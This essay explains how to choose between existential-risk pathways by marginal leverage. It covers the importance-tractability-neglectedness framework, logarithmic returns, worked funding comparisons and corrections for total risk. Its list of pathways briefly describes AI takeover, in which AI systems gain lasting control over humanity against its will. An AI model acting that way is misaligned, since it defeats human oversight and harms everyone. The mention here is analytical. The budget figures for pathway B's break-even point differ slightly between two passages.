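# Choosing what to work on when the likeliest catastrophe is not the one that extra effort would reduce most

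## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who try to prevent global catastrophes don't have enough money or working time to do everything that might help, so they have to choose. Suppose a funder with $10 million to give is weighing two dangers, A and B. She thinks A has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and B has a 1% chance. An adviser accepts both figures but still recommends spending the money on B.

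The advice to work on a less likely catastrophe may well be right, though it sounds like a mistake because most people would guard first against the danger they most expect. In an invented example, catastrophes A and B would be equally bad, and $10 million would lower either the chance of A from 3% to 2.99% or the chance of B from 1% to 0.95%. Spending the money on B would remove five times as much risk. Perhaps the money would achieve less against A because nobody knows how to prevent it, or because other donors have already paid for the cheapest precautions.

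The funder is asking where the next unit of resources, such as a dollar, a grant or a working year, should go, given what everyone else is already doing. How much she should give is a separate question. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) points out that a person can do more good either by devoting more resources to it or by using the same resources better. The choice between A and B is only about using them better. Leverage here means the expected good that one extra unit of effort does when spent on a given danger. Analysts usually estimate it by multiplying three factors.

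### Marginal effect and expected value

The marginal effect of a resource is the difference the next unit makes. The average effect is the total good done so far divided by the number of units used. Suppose a town's first fire station saves 60 houses a year, the second another 25 and the third another 5. Together they save 90 houses a year, an average of 30 each. A fourth station would probably save two or three more, but a councillor who looked only at the average would expect it to save 30.

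Additional work can also achieve more than the average effect of past work suggests. If a flood wall is one row of sandbags too low to keep a town dry, the average effect of the bags so far is zero, but one more row would keep the town dry. A field's record, good or poor, therefore does not show whether it should get the next dollar. Some charity evaluators already consider the effect of additional money. According to the encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism*, GiveWell, which assesses charities that help people in extreme poverty, looks at the additional benefit of each additional dollar.

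Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $500 has an expected value of $5, although no ticket holder ever collects $5. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, applies the same arithmetic to disasters in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. It calculates that taking one percentage point off the chance of everyone's death is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, or 1% of the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

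That figure means that in about 99 cases out of 100 the work would make no difference, because the catastrophe would have happened anyway or would never have come. 80,000 Hours says its willingness to back such uncertain work is among the most controversial assumptions behind its rankings, and acknowledges that others would rather work on problems where they can be more confident of helping.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

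An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term excludes disasters from which humanity would eventually recover, but it can include ones that leave survivors.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives two reasons to speak of existential catastrophe rather than simply extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is premature extinction. Second, some outcomes that leave people alive would be similarly bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence farming, with no technological civilisation ever emerging again. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

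The word "permanent" is hard to apply because nobody can observe permanence at the time. A world dictatorship might look unshakeable and fall after ten years. Greaves leans towards a definition based on the loss of expected value, though without claiming a conclusive argument for it. On that definition, an event can qualify because of what it makes likely, even if some chance of recovery remains. This suits the funder, who has to act on probabilities anyway.

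People disagree about how much worse an existential catastrophe is than other catastrophes. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. For someone who counts only people alive today, the second war is about 1% worse. For someone who also counts future generations, it is far worse, because none of them will exist. Greaves notes that this second judgement depends on disputed ethics. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think early extinction is bad, and it is unclear what follows from the view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people. People who hold either view would probably still want to prevent a permanent tyranny. Two funders with identical forecasts could therefore disagree about which dangers to prioritise.

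### The main pathways

A pathway is a distinct causal route to catastrophe. A house can burn down because of bad wiring or because of soot in the chimney. The owner loses the same house, but an electrician prevents one fire and a chimney sweep the other. Six pathways come up most often in what follows:

- AI takeover: AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, after developers build very powerful systems without adequate means of controlling them.
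- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, for instance by creating new weapons.
- Power concentration: a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.
- Gradual disempowerment: humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, with no single takeover.
- Engineered pandemic: a pathogen that people have modified to be more infectious or more deadly spreads around the world, after a deliberate release or a laboratory leak.
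- Nuclear war: states fight with nuclear weapons on a scale from which civilisation might not recover.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It mainly addresses the risk of AI takeover. It would not by itself prevent power concentration, because a would-be dictator would want an AI system that follows orders.

Gradual disempowerment is the least familiar entry. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in contrast to the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose the means by which they now keep institutions serving their interests, such as voting and consumer choice. 80,000 Hours compares this with states that live on oil or mineral revenue, which typically treat their citizens worse than states that depend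 on income tax because they do not need those citizens for economic power. A state that ran on chips and robots might need them even less. This could happen even if every AI system did what its user intended. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges that people disagree about whether the danger is serious and that it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

The six pathways overlap, and a single catastrophe may involve several of them. A terrorist group that used an AI model to design a virus would fall under both misuse and engineered pandemics. A technological race could lead to nuclear war if a government expected a rival to pull far ahead in AI and threatened to attack first. Nuclear war is also hard to separate from war between major states in general. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours folded nuclear weapons into the wider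 problem of great power conflict because they account for so much of the danger in the worst of these wars.

Other lists group AI risks differently. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, sorts threats by whether they arise from human intention, competitive pressure, accident or the AI systems' own goals.

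One problem that overlap creates for the funder is double counting. If she puts misuse at 2% and engineered pandemics at 2%, and half of each figure comes from the same event (a pandemic that somebody designed with the help of AI), the combined risk is 3%. Adding the two figures to get 4% would count the shared event twice, and she might also credit a grant against that event with twice its benefit.

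Smaller disasters could also affect the risk of larger ones. Convergence Analysis observes that an AI accident that did not threaten anyone's long-term future could still lower the risk of something worse by acting as a warning. AI-enabled misinformation could raise that risk by weakening a society's ability to respond to other threats.

### Cause prioritisation

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, then acting on the findings. MacAskill's definition is similar, but adds that "good" provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. Cause prioritisation is the part of the project that compares whole problem areas. A household does something similar when it decides whether to mend the roof or pay off a debt before comparing roofers. The Effective Altruism Forum's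 entry on *Cause prioritization* says the comparison between areas has received remarkably little attention, even though governments and philanthropists spend large sums trying to do good.

80,000 Hours' list of problems is meant to identify where an additional person can do the most good, given how society already distributes its effort. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easy it is to make progress on them. It also suggests imagining an ideal "world portfolio", the division of resources among all social problems that would do the most good, and then looking for the problems whose current resources fall furthest short of their ideal share.

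A list made in this way will look strange to most people, because a problem that everyone already recognised would be less neglected. It would also go out of date if enough people followed it. 80,000 Hours accepts both points and says its own list would have to be totally different if everybody took its advice.

80,000 Hours estimates that extra work on the most pressing problems could be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. These multiples are rough judgements that depend on how much weight one gives to future generations and how transformative one expects AI to be. The organisation is also fairly sure that its exact ranking of problems is wrong somewhere. The case for comparing problems is stronger than the case for any particular ranking, because a funder who refuses to compare them still ends up favouring some over others.

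### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about priorities often mix up what will probably happen, what would be worst and what anyone can change. For example, further warming is much more certain than the release of an engineered pathogen. 80,000 Hours, drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, considers warming of 2–3°C most likely, with floods, famines and fires. But it thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population, while it finds nothing in the panel's report to suggest that warming would destroy civilisation.

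How much extra effort could achieve depends on other facts, such as current spending and the measures still available. 80,000 Hours puts total climate finance at about $1.6 trillion and spending on preventing worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. It also lists practical steps governments could still take against pandemics, such as routinely sequencing waste water to catch new viruses early. On this account, an extra dollar probably does more against pandemics. Greaves's example of a permanently less habitable Earth suggests that the worst climate outcomes deserve more weight than 80,000 Hours gives them. But pointing out that warming is more likely does not by itself answer the argument, which is about how much extra effort would reduce each risk.

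Some people mistakenly conclude that they should work on a danger just because they expect it. Others hear that a researcher works on some grim possibility and assume she is predicting it, when she may think it improbable and have chosen it because her work would help most if it happened. Mary Phuong, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes believing that things will go badly, a claim about the world, from directing one's effort at the scenarios where they do, a decision about where to intervene.

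*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) separates how likely a disaster is from how much spending would reduce that likelihood. Participants played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers. For each danger, they saw the chance that the disaster would occur and the amount by which that chance would fall if the whole budget went to preventing it. In the first experiment, the 783 participants rightly tended to give more to the dangers that responded better to spending, but they spread the money more evenly than the best solution required. Lack of information was evidently not the only difficulty, since they had been given both numbers. A real funder has to estimate both, and the second is often harder to estimate because a forecast of how likely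 a disaster is doesn't show how much a grant would reduce that likelihood.

### Who has to choose

Foundations, governments and people choosing a career all face the question, and the right answer can differ between them even if they agree on every probability. A foundation can pay other people to do almost any kind of work, but a large grant may use up the best opportunities in a small field. A government can pass laws. Someone choosing a career has particular skills, so 80,000 Hours advises taking an excellent opening on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on the top problem. In its example, a great economist should look for a way to apply economics to the problem that worries her most rather than retrain as a biologist.

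## Measuring what an extra unit of effort achieves

An extra dollar does good on a pathway by making a catastrophe less likely, so its leverage is the product of two quantities:

leverage = (fall in the probability of catastrophe per extra unit of resources) × (what is at stake)

For example, if an extra $1 million lowers the chance that everybody dies by 0.002 percentage points, it saves, in expectation, 160,000 of the people now alive. The stakes can differ between pathways, but the method is easier to follow if we assume that all the catastrophes are equally bad and only the fall in probability matters.

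A pathway's probability limits how much any effort can reduce the risk from it, since nobody can take more than four percentage points off a 4% danger. This limit helps rule pathways out. If $10 million would lower one risk by 0.014 percentage points, spending it on a danger with a total probability of 0.01% cannot achieve a larger reduction, however easy that danger is to prevent. But probability doesn't show how much of the possible reduction the next dollar would achieve. A city on a fault line may be almost certain to have an earthquake this century, and no amount of spending will make it less likely.

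### A rule from search theory

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, has a simple rule for this kind of choice. For each place, the searcher multiplies the probability that the object is there by the chance that a search would find it if it were there, then divides by the effort the search would take. The searcher looks first in the place with the highest result.

Suppose a ring is in one of two boxes. There is a 60% chance that it is in the red box, but that box is so full of junk that a ten-minute search would find the ring only 20% of the time if it were there. There is a 40% chance that it is in the blue box, where a ten-minute search would find it 50% of the time if it were there. Ten minutes spent on the red box therefore has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance of finding the ring, and ten minutes on the blue box has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance. The searcher should start with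 the blue box even though the ring is probably in the red one.

If a look in the blue box took twenty minutes, the chance of finding the ring there would drop to 10% per ten minutes of searching, and the red box would come first. The order also changes as the search goes on. After one failed look in the blue box, the chance that the ring is there falls to 25%, so another look would have only a 12.5% chance of finding it, compared with 15% for the red box. Similarly, further spending on a catastrophe often achieves less, because donors fund the best opportunities first.

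Measuring what extra effort achieves is harder for a funder than for a searcher. A searcher can repeatedly hide a ring in a cluttered box and count how often she finds it, but a funder can't repeat history to count how often a grant prevents a war.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hardly anyone could say offhand how far $10 million would lower the risk of an engineered pandemic. Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky began to break such questions into parts that are easier to answer: how important a cause is, how tractable it is, and how uncrowded. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework* traces the method to his work on GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version, which 80,000 Hours adopted. It defines each factor as a ratio:

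- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying these ratios works like multiplying miles per litre by litres per dollar to get miles per dollar. The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. The result is good done per extra dollar, which is leverage.

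For a pathway to catastrophe, solving 1% of the problem means removing 1% of the risk from that pathway. The pathway's probability therefore counts towards its importance. Removing 1% of a 12% risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, while removing 1% of a 4% risk lowers it by 0.04 points.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt derived much the same three factors in a different way. He imagined an organisation that funds all the research on a problem and must decide whether to spend a dollar now or save it for a year. Spending it now adds k/z to the chance of a solution this year, where z is everything spent so far and k is a constant. The dollar is therefore worth k/z times the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, which the organisation should compare with a year's interest. The benefit corresponds to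 importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is robust.

His formula also suggests that errors about tractability matter less than one might fear. Suppose the funder thinks a solution has an even chance of arriving by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Then k is 0.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 0.11. If she thinks it would take 10,000 times the present level, k is about 0.05. An error of a factor of 100 in the spending required changes k by only a factor of two.

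That reassurance applies to problems that somebody could plausibly solve soon. Cotton-Barratt accepts that low tractability can make the whole estimate very low for a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, or a crewed voyage to another star, which is bound to be very hard.

### Two pathways compared

Pathway A has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and donors and governments already spend $2 billion a year on preventing it. Pathway B has a 4% chance and receives $200 million a year. The two are equally tractable, in that each doubling of spending on a pathway removes 5% of that pathway's risk. The funder has an extra $10 million.

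Her money would raise spending on A by 0.5%, which is 0.0072 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 2,010/2,000). For B, the increase is 0.0704 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 210/200). Multiplying each fraction by 5% gives the share of that risk she would remove. Multiplying that share by the pathway's probability gives the fall in total risk, before correcting for the chance that some other catastrophe happens anyway.

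| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 12% | 4% |
| Current yearly spending | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| That increase in doublings | 0.0072 | 0.0704 |
| Share of the pathway's risk removed | 0.036% | 0.352% |
| Fall in total risk (percentage points) | 0.0043 | 0.0141 |

An extra $10 million achieves about 3.33 times as much when spent on B as on A, because B is ten times as neglected while A is only three times as important, and ten divided by three is about 3.33. The exact ratio is slightly lower, at 3.26, because $10 million is large enough relative to B's budget that the last dollars achieve a little less than the first.

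At current budgets, an extra dollar would do more good on A than on B only if A were more than 3.26 times as tractable. If doubling spending removed 5% of B's risk, it would have to remove over 16.3% of A's. At equal tractability, an extra dollar would do more good on A if A's current budget were below about $610 million. B's advantage would also shrink as people acted on it, and once B had received roughly another $470 million a year, the next dollar would do as much good on either pathway.

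If the next doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving a problem, a doubling would be certain to solve one that was ten times as tractable. A problem that was a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most problems that people seriously consider probably lie between those extremes, which are a factor of 100 apart. A gap of 3.26 is well within that range, so a modest advantage in tractability could reverse the ranking of A and B. Some problems, such as teleportation, fall outside the range because nobody has a plan for attacking them, and no budget would produce much progress today.

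The budget figures involve judgement too. Cotton-Barratt uses total past spending when one organisation pays for everything, but current annual spending when several do. If A has received $2 billion a year for 20 years and B $200 million a year for two years, A's budget is ten times B's by the annual measure and 100 times B's by the cumulative one.

Other donors might also react to the grant. They may see it as a sign that the field is worth entering, or decide that the field no longer needs them. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they do neither, but suspects that extra money eventually displaces some of theirs.

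### Are returns really logarithmic?

Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of spending brings the same gain, so that going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) explains that this happens if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same as spending grows. Anyone who uses the same tractability figure for a problem at every level of spending is therefore assuming logarithmic returns.

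The comparison between A and B depends heavily on this assumption. If the share of risk removed grew with the square root of spending, on the same curve for both pathways, B would win by only about 4%. If every dollar removed the same share of either risk, no matter how much others had spent, A would win by three to one. The funder could therefore choose the wrong pathway by using the wrong curve, even if she had every probability and budget right.

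In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that a logarithmic curve is a good first approximation for fields made up of many different problems, such as a branch of research. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explains why with a hypothetical field that has ten problems costing about $1 million each to solve, ten costing $10 million and ten costing $100 million. If the expensive problems are no more valuable than the cheap ones, each batch does the same amount of good as the one before but costs ten times as much, so returns are logarithmic.

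The argument holds even if researchers don't choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once, with equal resources for each. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling total spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and near the beginning or end of a field.

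A single problem can also have logarithmic returns, but only in expectation. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), also by Cotton-Barratt, treats a problem as completely solved once spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. A funder with no idea where the threshold is might think it as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $100 million and $200 million. Each doubling of spending then has about the same chance of solving the problem.

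In this case the curve reflects what the funder doesn't know, and she should drop it when she has better information. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would still have been nearly useless, because $2 million could not have paid for delivering doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have achieved a lot.

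The historical evidence fits the logarithmic curve moderately well. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though it is unclear whether researchers have used up the easy discoveries or something else has slowed them down. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but something closer to a square root in young ones.

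The finding about young fields complicates applying the framework to catastrophes, because the framework often recommends young, small fields. If B's field is young, the near tie under the square-root curve may be a better guide than the 3.3 to 1 result. All this evidence also concerns discoveries and products that people can count. Nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe in the same way, so applying the curve to existential risk requires assuming that risk falls as knowledge grows.

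*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* also warns that the usual explanation for logarithmic returns, that people pick the low-hanging fruit first, largely assumes its conclusion. If the promise of different lines of inquiry varies enormously, progress could even level off towards a ceiling, which would look much like logarithmic progress over a wide range of effort.

### When a cause is too neglected

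If returns to funding are logarithmic, the first dollars spent on a problem are the most valuable. Saulius Šimčikas, an animal welfare researcher, once believed this about problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), he explains why he came to see extreme neglect as a disadvantage too. Someone has to build up the knowledge from scratch, start an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. A donor to suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund organisations that already have experience running them.

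Set-up costs of this kind mean that returns increase at first, so the best choice depends on how much money the funder has. Suppose a new field needs $30 million for training and equipment before it lowers any risk, and each further $10 million lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. A grant of $10 million would achieve nothing there and would be better spent on pathway B. A grant of $60 million would lower the risk by 0.09 points, compared with about 0.076 for pathway B. Splitting the $60 million between two such fields would achieve nothing, because it would cover only their set-up costs.

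In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that tractability already covers set-up costs, because early spending solves very little of the problem. Šimčikas agreed that the formula is true by definition, but found it confusing to use for new causes and thought it easier to ask directly what he could do and what it might lead to. He also noted that if current spending is zero, any grant is an infinite percentage increase, so the calculation fails. Another reader proposed measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size, so that the funder would at least see that the answer can differ between $10 million and $60 million.

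He calls his objection, which is narrower than his title suggests, a minor argument against starting work on a new cause. He thinks the value of learning whether the cause is promising can outweigh it. A small early grant can also be worthwhile because it attracts larger sums later.

Donny Feng thinks increasing returns are common. He argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off, and gives solar energy as an example. If he is right, returns in a well-funded field might still be growing rapidly, and a funder would be wrong to pass over it for being crowded.

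Falling costs of this kind can be consistent with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that each doubling of a product's output tends to cut its cost by a fixed percentage, which he explains by logarithmic returns to learning. If each advance halves the cost, two advances cut it to a quarter. Knowledge can therefore grow more and more slowly for each dollar spent while the number of solar panels per dollar keeps rising. A funder has to decide whether reducing a risk is more like gaining knowledge or buying panels. Research on a new disease is probably more like gaining knowledge, and stockpiling protective masks more like buying panels.

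Marginal reasoning also has difficulty with benefits that come in lumps. A campaign for an arms treaty, for example, may achieve nothing until the last necessary government signs. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) sympathise with effective altruism but argue that it relies on an unstated empirical assumption, and they call the resulting difficulty the problem of marginalism.

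Uncertainty removes some of the difficulty. If the campaign needs somewhere between zero and $100 million, with every sum equally likely, each $10 million has a 10% chance of being the contribution that makes it succeed. But if the funder knows that the campaign needs $100 million and that nobody else will contribute, her $10 million has no effect.

### Counting neglectedness twice

In everyday use, importance, neglectedness and tractability overlap, as Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016). A cause may still be important because nobody has worked on it, and it may still be tractable for the same reason, since the most promising approaches are untried. An evaluator can then count neglect under all three headings.

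An analyst might naturally take tractability to mean the share of risk that an extra dollar would remove. B scores ten times as high as A on that measure, purely because its budget is a tenth of the size. If the analyst then multiplies by neglectedness, B gains another factor of ten and appears better than A by about 33 to 1.

The formal definitions avoid the error by measuring tractability per percentage increase in resources. For people who use the framework informally, Wiblin suggests asking how tractable the cause would be if nobody were working on it, or how it compares with equally neglected causes. A commenter replied that this was odd because the evaluator starts with a view of the cause's overall effectiveness, splits it into three parts and recombines them, losing information at each step.

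Another error is changing the definition of the problem partway through an estimate. *ITN 201* (2025) warns that some estimates use a broad version of a problem for importance and a narrow one for current spending. For example, an analyst might count the whole danger from engineered pandemics but only the money spent on one kind of air filter. The same post warns against defining a problem so broadly that it includes parts nobody alive today can predictably affect, because a hopeful guess about tractability would then apply to those parts too.

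Adding up scores can also mislead. Adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities if each point stands for a fixed multiple, such as ten times as much, but not if the points are only impressions on a scale from one to ten.

### Estimating the marginal effect directly

John Halstead, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argued in 2019 that effective altruists relied on the framework too heavily. Anyone who knows all three quantities as 80,000 Hours defines them already knows how much good an extra dollar would do, so he questioned the point of estimating them separately. He preferred to estimate marginal cost-effectiveness directly wherever possible, because doing so saves time and doesn't require assuming that returns diminish.

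One of his examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who compared a well-tested anti-poverty programme with the work of economists who advise governments on growth. The programme produced about $1,720 of benefit for every $1,000 spent. Pritchett supposed that the world's economists cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years, and that China's change of economic course produced $14 trillion in extra output. If all those economists had raised the chance of that change by only four percentage points, their work would have produced an expected $560 billion, or about $1,870 for every $1,000. The calculation does not use the amount other people spend on promoting growth.

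However, the four percentage points are an assumption. Pritchett calculated how little the economists needed to achieve to beat the programme, but historians would have to establish whether they achieved it. A direct estimate of the effect of work against an unprecedented catastrophe would depend on a similar assumption, with less history to check it against.

Halstead kept the framework for cases where direct estimates are too hard. In his version, the analyst first compares each problem's size with the funding it receives, then judges whether other influences on tractability, such as political opposition and the need for coordination, are strong enough to change the ranking. This produces a rough ordering with no overall score, which he thought was as much as anyone should expect.

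Defenders of the framework answered that the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Most people would have trouble saying how much good $1,000 would do in AI safety research. They could more easily say how valuable a solution would be, how much of the problem doubling the resources would solve, and how much people already spend on it. They can also check each answer for plausibility before combining them. One reader doubted that this was easier, since either way the analyst has to estimate how much money it would take to solve the problem.

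"Against neglectedness" (2017) attacked the framework more sharply. It argued that the percentage increase in resources has no bearing on how much good a dollar does, because the framework multiplies by it and then divides by it again, as one could with any number. It also argued that people should check for diminishing returns in each field, because early work can make later work more productive, large problems use up their easy opportunities more slowly, and people often overlook the best opportunities even in crowded fields. The essay's author looked up 76 animal charities in Britain and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which he considered by far the most important near-term problem in that area.

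The comparison with dragons is weaker than it seems. Any quantity would cancel in the same way, but analysts can often look up current spending, and it tends to affect what the next dollar achieves. The point about checking each field is harder to answer, given how much the choice of curve changed the result for A and B. The author later went further, arguing that if people choose sensibly between causes, a field may be crowded because it is a good place to work. One reader replied that people choose much less carefully between causes than within them, so a large budget is weak evidence that a cause deserves more.

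Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, made a case similar to Halstead's in 2016. He argued that the framework is for assessing problems, whereas donors fund particular attempts to solve them. He thought it was useful for a first look at a cause, but that donors should then estimate what a particular project has achieved, consider how strong the evidence is, and ask whether new money would achieve as much as past money did.

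Linda Linsefors points out a related possibility in the title of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023). The figure of 0.0043 percentage points for pathway A is for a typical $10 million spent there. If a funder had good evidence that one project on A could lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points for the same money, that project would be a better choice than a typical grant on B, despite A's much larger budget.

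## How the other risks change the answer

The comparison between A and B left out that preventing one catastrophe saves nobody if another happens anyway. Humanity has to avoid every catastrophe to survive the century, so what a funder gains by reducing one risk depends on how large the others are.

Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, meaning that whether one strikes has no effect on whether the other does. One has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other has a 10% chance. The chance of escaping both is 10% × 90%, or 9%. Removing the 90% danger would raise that chance to 90%, a gain of 81 percentage points. Removing the 10% danger would raise it only to 10%, a gain of one point. The larger danger is nine times as probable but 81 times as valuable to remove, because removing the smaller one still leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe.

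### A rule for independent risks

Few people can remove a danger altogether. Jonas Moss, in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, asks which risk someone should work on if a whole career would reduce it only slightly. Let p be a pathway's probability and d the amount the person could take off it. The chance of surviving everything is the product of the chances of escaping each pathway, (1 − p) for each one. Work on one pathway changes only that pathway's factor, from 1 − p to 1 − p + d, so:

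new chance of survival = old chance × (1 − p + d) ÷ (1 − p) = old chance × (1 + d ÷ (1 − p))

The old chance is the same whichever pathway the person chooses, so the best choice is the pathway with the largest d ÷ (1 − p).

The reduction d is divided by 0.1 for the 90% danger and by 0.9 for the 10% danger, so someone would have to be nine times as effective against the 10% danger to justify choosing it. Cutting the 90% danger by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both from 9% to 9.9%. A nine-point cut in the 10% danger would have the same effect.

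Moss also shows that the rule still holds when the numbers are uncertain. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 20% or 80% can use 50%, provided that her uncertainty about each pathway is independent of her uncertainty about the others.

People find this kind of problem difficult when they see the dangers one at a time. In a study by Elga and colleagues, participants spread their imaginary budgets too evenly. The researchers give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall survival chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%, even though the second improvement looks more impressive. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the risk that any catastrophe occurs.

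### How Ord compares risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares dangers by how much each contributes to total existential risk, the chance that at least one of them causes an existential catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk* explains that the comparison works because it assumes existential catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity.

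Ord derives a Principle of Proportionality from this. If several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them "in proportion to [their] contribution to total risk". A has a probability of 12% and B has a probability of 4%, so B should get about a third of A's budget. This matches the earlier calculation, in which B's advantage ended once its budget reached about $670 million a year, a third of A's $2 billion.

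But the principle applies to the world's budget, so a single funder shouldn't split her money in the same proportions. She should give all of her $10 million to B because it has less than its ideal share.

"Contribution" is also ambiguous when risks are large. The 90% and 10% dangers contribute nine to one if measured by their probabilities, but 81 to one if measured by how much removing each would reduce total risk. If returns are logarithmic and the dangers are independent and equally tractable, the next dollar does equal good on both only when spending is split 81 to one in favor of the likelier one.

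*A critique of the precipice* objects that Ord accepts tractability as a key factor but makes hardly any effort to estimate it, and instead assumes ignorance. This matters because tractability changes the ideal division of the budget as much as probability does. If A were twice as tractable as B, A should get six times B's budget rather than three times.

### Why small risks hardly need the correction

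The adjustment for other dangers matters a great deal when their probability is 90% and very little when it is 4% or 12%. For A and B, it multiplies B's advantage by 0.88 ÷ 0.96, which lowers it from about 3.3:1 to about 3.0:1, so the funder would still choose B.

Elga agrees that the effect makes little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and notes that Ord makes the same point in an appendix. He also works out some intermediate cases. If the chances of escaping two dangers are 90% and 99%, raising the 90% slightly does 10% more good than raising the 99% by the same amount. If the lower chance is 80%, raising it does about 24% more good.

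Ord's own estimate of the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is one in six. No single pathway can be more probable than that, so the correction can favour even the likeliest pathway by at most 20% over a negligible one. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 90% likely should give the correction a lot of weight. A pandemic specialist with that view needs a very large advantage in her own field to justify staying there.

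### Exclusive, correlated and shared risks

All this assumes that the pathways are independent. Whether or not they are, reducing one risk helps only in cases where no other catastrophe would have happened anyway. If the pathways are independent, the share of such cases equals the chance of avoiding all the other catastrophes.

If two pathways exclude each other, the correction disappears. Suppose ships on a northern route may hit an iceberg and ships on a southern route may meet pirates, but no ship takes both routes. A ship saved from an iceberg is then never lost to pirates. Total risk is the sum of the two risks, so cutting either one by a percentage point cuts the total by a percentage point, and B's advantage over A goes back to about 3.3 to 1.

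Real pathways seldom exclude each other so neatly. AI takeover and power concentration are exclusive as final outcomes, because AI systems and a human dictator can't both have permanent control of the world. But if preventing a takeover left a dictator free to seize power, some of the benefit would still be lost. The funder therefore has to ask what would happen after a takeover was prevented, which is harder to answer than whether the two outcomes are compatible.

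Many dangers are correlated because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war between major powers, which would not itself be an existential catastrophe. If the war happens, two other dangers each have a 50% chance of ending civilisation, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. In either case, the two dangers are independent of each other. Each then has a 14% chance overall of ending civilisation, and the chance that at least one of them does is 22.8%.

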